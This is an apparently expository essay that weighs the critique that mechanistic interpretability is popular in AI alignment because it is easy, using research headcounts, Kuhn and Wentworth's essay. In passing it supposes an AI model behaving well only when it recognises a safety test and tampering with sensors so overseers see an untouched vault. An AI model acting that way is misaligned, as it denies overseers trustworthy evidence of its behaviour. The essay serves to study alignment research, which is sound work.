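# The Streetlight Critique of Mechanistic Interpretability's Popularity in AI Alignment

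## What the streetlight critique says

The streetlight critique is an objection to how AI alignment researchers divide their effort. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who oversee them. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of alignment that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Critics say this branch attracts so many researchers because progress there is easy to make and show, while the problems that safety depends on are elsewhere. Defenders answer that checking whether an AI system is safe will require this kind of work.

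### The parable

The name comes from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight and helps him look. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether the man is sure he lost them here. The drunk says no, he lost them in the park, but the light is better here.

The details of the joke vary. A posting on a linguists' mailing list, *Joke*, reprints a version from the October 1932 issue of *Boys' Life*, in which a Mr Snoop, apparently sober, has lost a five-dollar bill in the next block. By 1945, when Evan Esar included the joke in his dictionary, it had a policeman, a drunk and a lamppost. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied it to research methods. He called the fault "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought that it spoiled much of the work in the behavioural sciences. The journalist David Freedman coined the more familiar name, the "streetlight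 effect", in Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* in 2010.

Freedman's main example comes from cardiology. Heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats survive more often than others, so in the early 1980s doctors began to prescribe drugs that suppress irregular beats. The drugs steadied the heartbeat, but by Freedman's figure they also killed about 56,000 patients a year. Cardiologists did not realise this until the early 1990s because they had tracked heart rhythm, which they could measure at once, and overlooked deaths, which take longer to count.

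Freedman attributes this to the difficulty of measurement, not to stupidity. Scientists often cannot cleanly measure the thing they care about, so they measure something near it and hope that is good enough. Noam Chomsky has told the joke as a fair picture of science, which he thinks has no other choice. The parable alone therefore does not show that any researcher is making a mistake. The drunk is foolish because he knows he dropped his keys in the park and could look for them there. A searcher who does not know where the keys are, or who could not see anything in the park, is not foolish in the same way. Critics of interpretability have to show both that alignment researchers know where to look and that they could make progress by looking there.

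### Interpretability and circuits

Developers build a modern AI system by designing a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good, rather than by writing the system line by line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with nearly thirty authors, says that developers almost never understand how the resulting network does what it does. A network can therefore pass a test for the wrong reason. One example in the review is an image model that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

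The pattern in the fish example could do harm in alignment, where a model might behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it gives them a reason to examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by its use. Someone understands a network's decisions when knowledge of the mechanism lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal. The usual route, reverse engineering, has three steps:

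1. Break the network into simpler parts.
2. Propose what each part does and how the parts work together.
3. Test the proposal.

Modular addition is a good small example. It works like a twelve-hour clock, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that had learned modular addition. A person would add the two numbers and subtract twelve if the total was more than twelve. The network had instead learned a method based on waves, which the researchers worked out only after it had been trained.

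The method treats each number as an angle. On a clock with *n* hours, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*n* for some whole number *k*. The network represents the sine and cosine of that angle, and does the same for *b*. A school trigonometry identity then gives the sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A companion identity gives the sine. To choose an answer, the network in effect scores every candidate hour *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right hour. It does this for several values of *k* at once and adds the scores, so the right hour stands out clearly.

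The parts of the network that carry out these steps, with the connections between them, form a circuit. To call them a circuit is to claim that they produce this behaviour, and that claim needs testing. If it is true, disabling the circuit should stop the network from adding, while disabling everything else should not. Researchers use interventions like these to test an explanation's faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches what the network computes.

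Large language models are much harder to take apart. Single neurons, the obvious pieces to study, often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. They hope that each feature will have one meaning. Other researchers start with a concept, such as whether a statement is true, and train a simple classifier called a probe to detect it in the model's internal activity. Probes take little compute, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that they detect correlations, so a probe may find a signal that the model never uses.

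Interpretability researchers also disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team reports that it has moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now picks safety problems, uses whatever tools work on them, and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which have an objective result and are chosen because success would indicate progress towards a safety goal. This change partly concedes the critics' point, because the team's first stated aim is now to work directly on problems that must be solved for advanced AI to turn out well.

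### Normal science and preparadigmatic fields

Both sides borrow terms from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, he defines normal science as research based on past achievements that a scientific community accepts for a time as its foundation. He calls such an achievement, like Newton's *Opticks*, a paradigm. It must be impressive enough to win people over from rival approaches, and it must leave them plenty of work to do. Kuhn calls most of this work mopping up, such as measuring a constant more exactly or extending a law to a case its discoverer never treated.

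In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn compares normal science to solving puzzles. A puzzle must have an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. A boxful of pieces drawn at random from two mixed jigsaws is not a puzzle, because it may have no solution. A child who scatters the pieces of an ordinary jigsaw into a pretty pattern has not solved it. A problem doesn't have to be important to be a puzzle, and a paradigm can even cut a community off from important problems that don't fit the puzzle form. In return, scientists get problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving, which is one reason normal science seems to move so fast.

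Members of a preparadigmatic field have no such agreement about what the problems are, which methods to use or what would count as success. Before Newton, one school of optics held that light was particles given off by bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that it involved something the eye sends out. Each writer had to build the subject from its foundations, and spent as much effort arguing against the other schools as explaining light. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, such a field has little opportunity for collective progress, though one school may make a breakthrough and draw in the others.

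Kuhn also writes that people in a field without a paradigm mostly collect the facts that are easiest to reach. Searching where the light is best, as in the parable, is therefore at least as common in immature fields as in mature ones.

Alignment still looks preparadigmatic in this sense. Researchers need not agree on whether progress means a theorem about idealised agents or a fall in how often a chatbot misleads its users. Wentworth (2024) had hoped that the field would settle into a paradigm, but concludes in *The Field of AI Alignment* that streetlighting won instead. Interpretability is closer to normal science, with shared tools, small models that anyone can restudy and results that others can check. It does not fully qualify, because Sharkey and colleagues say that the current methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

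### Tractability, legibility and career value

Critics tend to call interpretability "easy" and leave it there. The word covers three attractions, which often occur together but need not.

Tractability is the progress we can expect from an additional unit of work. Suppose a researcher spends a month correcting wrong labels in a benchmark that many safety teams use. The work is tractable, since each hour improves the benchmark by a predictable amount, but hardly anyone outside those teams will notice it, and it will do little for her next job application.

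Legibility is how easily outsiders, such as funders, employers and reviewers, can see that work is good. A proof of a famous, precisely stated unsolved problem would be legible, because an expert could check it and everyone else could take the expert's word. But another year of work on the problem may well bring a proof no closer, and a researcher who fails is left with a gap on their CV and few new skills that employers want.

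Career capital is the skills, credentials and contacts that improve a person's later prospects. For example, an engineer might spend a year at a large AI company on a confidential safety project that stalls. Her work brings the problem no closer to a solution and outsiders cannot judge it, but she leaves with experience of large-scale training and useful contacts.

A newcomer can finish a typical project on a circuit in a small model within months. Other people can rerun its interventions, and the programming is close to what AI companies pay for.

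The force of the critique depends on which of these reasons draws researchers to interpretability. Tractability is a respectable reason to choose a problem, since the purpose of the work is to make progress. A critic who shows only that interpretability is tractable has therefore given a reason in its favor. Legibility is a good reason only to the extent that outsiders can tell valuable work from work that just looks valuable. Career capital benefits researchers, but it helps alignment only if they later use it for alignment work.

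### The critique in four premises

The full critique runs as follows.

1. A very large share of alignment researchers work on interpretability.
2. The ease, visibility and career value of the work explain that share.
3. The alignment problems that matter most lie elsewhere.
4. Where ease has drawn effort to the wrong place, some of that effort should move.

The critique's premises need different kinds of evidence. A survey or a count of papers could settle how large a share of alignment work mechanistic interpretability takes up. A count cannot support the explanation of that share, which is a claim about motives and selection, because two fields of the same size may have grown for quite different reasons. To say where the important problems lie, a critic needs a view of how advanced AI might go wrong. The last premise is a judgement about what people ought to do.

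A weaker version of the critique can drop premises 1 and 2. If the most important problems lie outside interpretability, and more work on them would do more good, then effort should shift to them, whether researchers chose interpretability out of ambition, caution or honest error. This holds whether 10 or 60 per cent of alignment researchers work on interpretability, since the share mainly affects how many people could move.

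The claim about motives is still useful to the critics for a narrower purpose. A student who sees hundreds of able people working on a problem will tend to infer that it is worth solving. If those people chose the problem because it is easy, that inference is much weaker. This removes one argument for interpretability but does not provide one against it, because people can pick the right problem for a poor reason.

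Premise 3 also has a narrower form. A critic may accept that interpretability is worth doing but object to the problems and measures its researchers choose, such as studying clock arithmetic instead of deception in a large model, or using a convenient score instead of a hard test. In this version, the neglected work is within interpretability itself, so the critic doesn't have to claim anything about the rest of alignment.

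Premise 4 can be limited to newcomers. People who have spent years on circuits may do best to stay, since they would lose much of their skill by moving, while the next ten graduates go to other problems. But anyone who argues for even a small shift has to estimate what the people who move would achieve. Even if the keys are in the park, another searcher won't necessarily find them there if the park is pitch dark and she has no torch.

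### The reply from verification

The main reply also has four steps.

1. Before people can rely on a powerful AI system, someone must verify that it is safe, and good behaviour in tests will not be enough.
2. Verification needs well-posed problems, measurable results and findings that accumulate.
3. Interpretability provides these, and they are much of what attracts researchers to it.
4. Its attractions are therefore reasons to work on it, and its popularity is at least partly deserved.

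Interpretability researchers do have goals of this kind. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the field's aims include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how they will act in untested situations. Gao gives the more general reason that mechanistic understanding can make it much easier to find out what is going on in a model.

A defender who argues this way can accept much of the critique, including that interpretability is crowded and even that people chose it because it is easier. She disputes the third premise, because she thinks interpretability research can provide at least some of what alignment needs.

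This reply is incomplete, because Freedman's cardiologists had the same virtues the defender claims for interpretability. They had a well-posed question (does this drug steady the heartbeat?), an instrument that measured the answer, and results that built on one another. Their patients still died, because the doctors were measuring the wrong thing. The defender therefore needs a further premise, that the quantities interpretability researchers measure bear on the faults people fear. A faithful account of how a network does clock arithmetic verifies only that it does clock arithmetic, which may not bear on those faults.

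Some defenders instead argue that researchers are right to work where they can make progress, whatever verification turns out to require. This argument depends only on tractability, so it can succeed even if the reply based on verification fails.

### Three grades of verification

"Verifying safety" can mean anything from spotting a familiar bug to guaranteeing that a system will never do a certain thing. A tool can be good for the first and useless for the second, so it helps to distinguish three grades of verification.

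**Finding a fault of a known kind.** A researcher may suspect, for example, that a model tells users what they want to hear. She collects flattering and frank answers and trains a probe to distinguish them using the model's internal activity. The probe is successful if it detects flattery when it is present, seldom raises a false alarm, and works better than simpler methods. If reading the model's answers or asking the model reveals the flattery just as well, the probe adds little.

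**Finding an unsuspected fault.** In this case the checker doesn't know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. The search is harder because she has no examples of the fault to train a probe on. She has to notice something odd among many internal features, most of them harmless, and then show that it affects what the model does. A fair trial needs a model with a fault known only to the organisers, and a comparison group that looks for the same fault without interpretability tools.

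One clear instance is enough to show that a model has a fault, but ruling the fault out requires a claim about every input the model might receive, and tests alone can't fully support that claim. Suppose a checker runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) to the power 10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0003. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the kind she tested. A model that answers a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day. The bound also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests, and evaluation awareness undermines this assumption.

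An explanation of the mechanism could in principle do better. The angle formula for clock arithmetic covers every pair of hours, including pairs that nobody has tried. But an explanation can rule out a fault only if it is complete as well as faithful, at least for every part of the network that could produce the fault. If a researcher can account for nine-tenths of what a model computes, the fault may be in the remaining tenth. Success at the lower grades does not make up for the missing part, since finding ten hidden faults is good evidence that a tool can find faults but does not show whether any remain.

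## How many alignment researchers work on interpretability

The critique starts from the claim that a very large share of alignment researchers work on interpretability. The most striking figures in its favour are about newcomers in 2023. That June, students at ARENA, an advanced training programme in AI safety, finished 16 research projects, 14 of them on interpretability. Students at three successive ML4Good bootcamps, which also introduce people to the field, took to interpretability first as well. Apart Research, which organises hackathons (short research contests) on AI safety, attracted 3.12 times as many people to its interpretability hackathons as to its other technical ones. At MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, interpretability places were among the hardest to get.

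Only ARENA's figure is a share. The hackathon figure compares attendance at different kinds of event, so the share also depends on how many of each kind there were. Interpretability events would have drawn 76 per cent of participants if Apart had held one for every other technical hackathon, but 44 per cent if only one event in five had been on interpretability. Competition for MATS places measures demand for interpretability relative to the places on offer, and that demand includes rejected applicants, who may never do the work.

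Even in 2023, interpretability's popularity among established researchers was less clear. Two safety organisations, Conjecture and Redwood Research, had partly moved away from it by the middle of the year. But Apollo Research, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had new interpretability teams, and Anthropic still had one.

### Staff at safety organisations

Organisations that work on technical AI safety had about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time researchers as one person, according to a headcount from September 2025. Technical AI safety includes alignment and related work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. An earlier estimate for 2022 was about 300.

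The compiler gave each organisation a single category. Ten organisations fall under interpretability:

- Anthropic, with 40 FTEs
- Goodfire, with 29
- Transluce, with 15
- David Bau's academic group, with 12
- six smaller groups, with 26 between them

Interpretability accounts for 122 of the 620 people counted, or about 20 per cent. It is the largest speciality, ahead of evaluations with 100 people, although a miscellaneous category is larger than either. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, has 8.

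The accuracy of the 20 per cent figure depends on how researchers are categorised. It includes all 40 of Anthropic's people as interpretability researchers, yet Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams at the company, and only one of them is called Interpretability. The opposite error affects Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both have interpretability teams, but all 30 people at Google DeepMind and all 15 at OpenAI are counted under other headings.

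If nobody at Anthropic did interpretability, the total would drop to 82 people, or 13 per cent, and evaluations would be the larger speciality. If everyone in the headcount at all three companies did it, the total would be 167, or 27 per cent. These limits cover only the three companies, and some interpretability researchers work at other organisations with mixed programmes. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has published work on reading models' internals, but all 50 of its technical staff count under evaluations.

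The denominator matters as much. Someone who thinks of alignment narrowly might leave out organisations that mainly run evaluations, work on security or forecast AI progress. Someone who thinks of AI safety broadly would add the 489 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The same 122 people then make up quite different shares:

| Group counted in September 2025 | Interpretability | Everyone | Share |
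|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, without evaluations, security and forecasting | 122 | 494 | 25% |
| All technical safety staff | 122 | 620 | 20% |
| Technical and non-technical safety staff | 122 | 1,109 | 11% |

These figures are rough. The compiler looked for organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, objected that the centre had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 listed. He also pointed out that the count omitted Chinese groups and academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. Nobody knows whether the missing people do more interpretability than those counted, so the true share could be higher or lower.

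The headcount also records when each organisation was founded, which gives a rough view of recent entrants. Organisations founded in 2024 had 83 staff, 57 of them (69 per cent) at interpretability organisations. Those founded in the first nine months of 2025 had 24 staff, none of them at interpretability organisations. Both groups are small, and Goodfire alone accounts for half of the 57, so neither year alone is a reliable guide to whether interpretability is growing.

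### What counts as interpretability

Arb Research's review divided technical safety into research agendas and estimated the staff on most of them. Fourteen of the agendas are on interpretability. The largest is reverse engineering, with an estimated 100 to 200 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, has 50 to 100. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a page from the same review, gives 30 to 60 for that agenda.

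The fourteen estimates add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs. Dividing that by the 620 people in the headcount gives a share of between 62 and 151 per cent, which is plainly wrong. One reason is that Arb Research includes many academics whom the headcount leaves out. The fourteen estimates also overlap. Pragmatic interpretability and a residual category called "other interpretability" have the same estimate and the same ten names, among them Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Neither man is likely to be working full-time on either agenda.

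Counting only work that mainly tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it gives a more believable number. This leaves out some of the fourteen agendas, such as data attribution, which traces behaviour to training examples, and one that compares AI systems with human learning. The three agendas closest to the narrower definition are reverse engineering, sparse coding and causal abstraction, which checks whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Together they have 160 to 330 FTEs, again with some overlap. This fits a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin in which Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said the field had grown to a couple of hundred people.

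The count also depends on which work is included, even if nobody changes jobs. Google DeepMind's team has turned from reverse engineering to pragmatic work, so a count of reverse engineers would now leave out people who would still count as interpretability researchers. The headcount lists Transluce, which builds AI tools that explain other AI systems, as an interpretability organisation, but Arb Research puts it under a different heading.

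Arb Research's lists of papers and posts avoid the mismatch between numerator and denominator because both come from the same review. The review has 772 entries, counting a paper once for each agenda it appears under. Interpretability accounts for 202 of them, or 26 per cent. The three narrower agendas account for 80, or 10 per cent.

If interpretability is easier to publish than other alignment research, as its critics think, its share of the entries will be higher than its share of the effort. A theorist who spends two years on a definition, for example, may contribute one entry or none. Arb Research says that it tries to include early and illegible work but mostly fails, and so captures problems on which people can already write a paper.

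Despite these faults, the review shows that the agendas differ greatly in size. The eight theoretical agendas with staff estimates total only 14 to 73 FTEs. AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to cause harm, has 5 to 50. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, has 10 to 100. Interpretability, even narrowly defined, has more people than any of these three groups at the lower estimates, and more than all three combined at the upper estimates.

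Arb Research's review counts more people working on iterative alignment than on interpretability. It puts more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on better outputs. Most of this is the ordinary work of AI companies' post-training teams, which turn a raw language model into a usable product. Whether these people count as alignment researchers depends on the definition. Including them would sharply reduce interpretability's share of the field, but a critic could reasonably reply that they would be doing much the same job if nobody had ever worried about advanced AI.

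Interpretability's share of alignment spending would also differ from its share of researchers. A researcher at a large AI company usually costs far more in pay and computing power than a doctoral student, so the share of spending could be higher if interpretability researchers are more concentrated in companies than other alignment researchers are. Arb Research names funders for most agendas but seldom gives the sums, and for sparse coding it lists the funders as "everyone, roughly".

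### From a large share to an excessive one

The counts support a moderate version of the first premise. Interpretability is one of the largest specialities in technical safety, and most reasonable counts put it between a tenth and a quarter of the field. The counts do not support the stronger claim that most alignment researchers work on it. Most of ARENA's projects in June 2023 were on interpretability, but there is little sign that most people employed in the field have ever worked on it.

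The trainees' preference for interpretability does not appear to have carried over to the field as a whole. The number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21 per cent a year, and after two years at that rate, 32 per cent of the staff are people added in that time. If 14 in 16 of them had gone into interpretability, they alone would make up 28 per cent of the field, but the headcount puts all interpretability staff at only 20 per cent. The headcount misses interpretability researchers at mixed organisations, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But it fits the obvious explanation that many people try interpretability as students and then take whatever job they can get, or find that they prefer something else.

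A critic who calls interpretability's share of researchers excessive needs to know what those people would otherwise be doing, which a headcount does not show. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 of them in interpretability, and 30 engineers who would otherwise have built commercial products join the interpretability group. Interpretability's share rises from 20 to 38 per cent, but the other agendas still have 80 people. If the 30 had come from those agendas instead, the share would have risen to 50 per cent and the other agendas would have shrunk from 80 people to 50.

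The agendas also don't need equal numbers of researchers. One may have many questions that researchers can work on separately, while another may depend on an idea that ten people are about as likely to have as a hundred. The small size of the theoretical agendas could therefore mean either that the field neglects them or that few people can currently contribute to them.

According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Nanda thinks that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, but that it still needs people. These views are consistent, because another interpretability researcher can be useful even if that person would be more useful elsewhere.

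## Why researchers choose interpretability

Critics say that people choose interpretability because it is easy to make progress on, easy to show to others and good for a career. The fullest account of how this could happen is John Wentworth's December 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*. Wentworth, who works on the theoretical side of alignment, takes it as given that most of the field is searching under the streetlight, and tells readers who disagree to argue about it elsewhere. He describes two mechanisms that he thinks led the field there, selection and "flinching away".

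### Selection

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model's answers to match the information inside it, even when people cannot check those answers. Bob spends that time on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Alice comes to understand why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

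Funders can easily see that a newcomer is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure what the work does for humanity's survival, so they reward the progress they can see. If this happens to hundreds of newcomers, most of those who remain will be working on easy problems, even if nobody has a bad motive.

To illustrate how strong the effect can be, suppose that 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on interpretability. Suppose also that each year 30 per cent of those on the hard problem stay with it, compared with 80 per cent of those in interpretability.

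| | Hard problem | Interpretability | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one year | 15 | 40 | 73% |
| After two years | 4.5 | 32 | 88% |
| After three years | 1.4 | 25.6 | 95% |

The ratio of interpretability researchers to the others grows by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, every year. After three years it is 19 to 1, even though the newcomers split evenly and nobody chose interpretability because it was easy.

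A real field also takes in new people. If another 50 join each side every year, interpretability's share levels off at about 78 per cent, because the newcomers are evenly split. But newcomers may copy the people already there, or go where there are the most mentors. If each new group divides in the same proportions as the survivors, the share keeps rising, reaching 95 per cent after three years, as in the table, and 98 per cent after four.

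A quite different explanation would produce the same numbers. Suppose that every researcher asks honestly once a year whether the work is helping to make AI safe, and leaves if the answer is no. If 80 per cent of the interpretability researchers and 30 per cent of the others stay, the table is the same as before, but people have stayed because the work is valuable. This is a problem for critics, because we can't tell from a large share which explanation is true. Wentworth accepts this, and says that under his selection model the easy things may turn out to be the right ones to work on.

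His example hides the difficulty because he tells us that Alice is right to see no way forward and that Bob's results bring nobody closer to solving alignment. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* objected to both judgements, arguing that the theoretical objections to ELK and debate do not rule out a messy combination of partial solutions, and that people often abandon a method at the first apparent hurdle. If Alice did that, selection removed someone who should have persisted, and Bob may also have been right to continue.

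If people leave other problems faster than they leave interpretability, its share should be higher among experienced researchers than among beginners. Checking this properly would take good records, but the rough figures available suggest the opposite. Interpretability was far more common among ARENA's students than it is among the field's staff. Those students also chose their projects before attrition could have affected the group, so something else must have drawn them to interpretability.

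### Flinching away

Wentworth agrees that selection is not enough, because even individual newcomers drift towards easy problems. His example is Carol, who also starts on ELK. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. A system guarding a vault, for instance, could feed the camera a picture of an untouched vault. In the extreme case, nobody can detect the failure, so nobody can learn from it, test a repair or train the system to behave differently. Carol briefly wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't rely on accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and turns back to something easier within seconds.

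Wentworth thinks researchers flinch away from the hard problem first and find reasons afterwards. Carol, his hypothetical researcher, may add a simplifying assumption and say the problem would be impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is useful progress at the margin, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. If someone argues her out of one reason, he expects her to find another. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether the easier problem leads anywhere, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

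But sensible researchers give these reasons too. Simplifying a problem is a standard way to start on it, and a critic who treats every such reason as an excuse leaves Carol no possible defence. Her later work is better evidence of her motives. If she added the assumption to learn something, she should eventually try to remove it, but if she flinched, she will probably move on to another problem with the same assumption. Someone could follow a few dozen projects for several years and count how often researchers return to the difficulty they set aside, but Wentworth cites no study of this kind.

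Wentworth mentions a workshop on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players win by changing the rules. Participants had to plan a whole solution before making a move. He had heard that they very reliably added an assumption and then declared the level impossible without it. This second-hand report is some evidence that people behave like Carol. But every level of the game has a solution, as Kuhn's puzzles do, so a player who calls a level impossible is always wrong, while Carol may be right.

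Other alignment researchers disagreed about whether the flinch happens. One doubted it because the field rewards people who point out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier people had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third thought that most people never work out what it would take to make superintelligent AI go well, so they have nothing to flinch from. A clear explanation of the hard problem might help them, but it would do little for Carol, who has already seen the problem and has no way to start working on it.

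### What Wentworth thinks of interpretability

None of these examples is about interpretability, since Bob works on debate and Alice and Carol work on ELK. When Leo Gao, who defends ambitious interpretability, raised the subject in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth largely exempted it from his complaint. He thought about 90 per cent of interpretability research was bad, usually because of streetlighting. But he said its culture was much closer to what he would want from the whole alignment field, and that the pressures affecting which ideas spread "don't seem too bad". He said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as he expected.

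Critics of interpretability can still use his mechanisms, which may apply to cases he didn't consider, but they can't cite him as saying that interpretability is popular because it is easy. To the extent that he objects to interpretability, it is mainly because he thinks it will take too long.

Gao had raised the subject as part of a wider argument that in most fields, bad incentives produce a lot of bad work and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth replied that his complaint was that the bad work in alignment spreads best, not that there is a lot of it. Gao answered that this had also been true of research on making AI more capable, which succeeded anyway. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone at first noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow.

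Gao's examples weaken the inference from "the popular work is bad" to "the field is failing". They also weaken any defense of interpretability based on its popularity, because most of the popular research in his story was not the research that mattered. Gao said only that interpretability might eventually work very well or might be a dead end.

### Commercial value

Companies can also select among views. Wentworth describes a hypothetical chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI but also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults one thinker who believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and another whose view, read generously, leaves some room for racing. The executive adopts the second view, perhaps sincerely, and the company carries on as before.

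A company can fund interpretability research without slowing down. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 forum post, suggests that the research may also serve the company's commercial interests. It compares interpretability to the space race, which took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak and had a military use, because landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, a company that can see how its model works may find inefficiencies and build a better product. Researchers who believe they are saving the world would then also be doing work their employer wanted anyway.

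The post's evidence for this use is Hyena, a language model design meant to handle long texts with less computation than a standard transformer. Its designers said they had used interpretability benchmarks to evaluate it. The author advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, not just whether they can imagine a way it could do good.

Several commenters thought the post's explanation was wrong. One argued that interpretability had not yet led to any major advance in AI capabilities that would not have happened without it, and that a paper introducing a technique is weak evidence that the technique is any good. A company that wanted better products would prefer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If commercial value were the main reason for interpretability's popularity, it should have been less popular than it was.

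Others replied that interpretability may help companies in ways that are hard to trace. Chris Olah, who pioneered this kind of research, has shaped how many people think about neural networks, much as a good algebra textbook shapes the mathematicians who learn from it. They may well be right, but this does little to support the argument about incentives, because a single company has the least reason to pay for benefits that spread across a whole industry. One commenter pointed out that a far-sighted company might pay for them anyway, but that choice would depend more on its leaders' vision than on market pressure.

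The space race is also an awkward comparison. Another commenter said that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo budget, and that NASA tended to adapt rockets the military already had. A different commenter thought the US government mainly wanted to show neutral countries that its system was superior. If so, Apollo was funded because the whole world could see a moon landing. That explanation is closer to what critics say about interpretability's visibility than to a hidden military use.

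### Clean projects and an audience

The commenter who doubted interpretability's commercial value had a simpler explanation. Researchers can make progress in interpretability because the projects have clear limits and the results come quickly. Most other research that might help align very capable AI has neither advantage, and the commenter called it soul-grinding. The commenter often argues that the field is searching under the streetlight, and didn't think this claim needed a hidden commercial motive to support it.

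Another commenter had talked to a fair number of people who joined the field to do interpretability. They found it easier to understand than other alignment research and its projects cleaner, and it seemed less strange to academics and to people who had not spent long thinking about alignment. This account is the closest thing in the debate to direct evidence about motives, but it is one person's impression of an unknown number of people, all of whom had already chosen interpretability.

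Newcomers to interpretability don't have to invent a problem either. The list of open problems that Sharkey and colleagues published in September 2025 has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several non-profits. A student who picks a question from it knows that people at all these places think it's worth answering, and some of them may later review her paper or job application. A student who wants to work on ELK without trusting the sensors first has to persuade people that her question is well-formed.

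The prestige a researcher gains from working on interpretability depends on the audience. In 2023 the forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called mechanistic interpretability probably the most broadly respected direction in alignment. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were used to responses ranging "from skepticism to dismissal". Opinion may have changed in between, or alignment funders may have respected the work while much of the wider AI research community did not. In the second case, legibility could explain why someone already committed to alignment would choose interpretability, but not why an ambitious academic would.

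### Career capital

Some commenters on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* thought career incentives explained the commercial link. One argued that interpretability trains people for ordinary machine-learning engineering better than any other part of alignment does. This commenter was quite confident that many young researchers choose it partly for that reason, since they can take a very well-paid job elsewhere if alignment doesn't work out for them. The post's author readily accepted that this might matter more than the usefulness of the research, and later listed it among the points the post had left out.

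The commenter also argued that companies have their own reasons to encourage researchers to choose interpretability. Interpretability internships fit the way companies already hire, their staff know how to judge the work, and some interns may later move to teams that make AI more capable. Another commenter doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers in order to move them to such teams, but thought it plausible for junior posts at Anthropic. Neither commenter provided hiring records to support these claims.

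A student may choose interpretability as career insurance even if no employer planned to move her to another team. But another commenter suggested that the cause and effect could also run the other way. Someone who already enjoys machine learning, or has worked in it, may choose interpretability because it uses what they know. They would end up with the same skills and job offers as the student who wanted insurance.

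Career capital also explains only part of interpretability's popularity. It could explain why a student chooses interpretability over the mathematical theory of idealised agents, which few employers need. It explains much less well why she would choose interpretability over evaluations or over training models to behave better. Both involve running experiments on large models, and AI companies' post-training teams train models to behave better every day. If students chose on career grounds alone, some of those who now choose interpretability should choose these alternatives instead.

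The same comparison helps test the other explanations. Quick feedback, for example, distinguishes interpretability from theory but not from most other experimental work. Interpretability is unusual in offering scientific discovery as well as quick results and a marketable skill. A researcher might choose it over evaluations out of curiosity, because finding out how a network does arithmetic is more interesting than writing another test. That is a different motive from wanting the easiest problem or believing that safety most needs this work.

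### Telling the explanations apart

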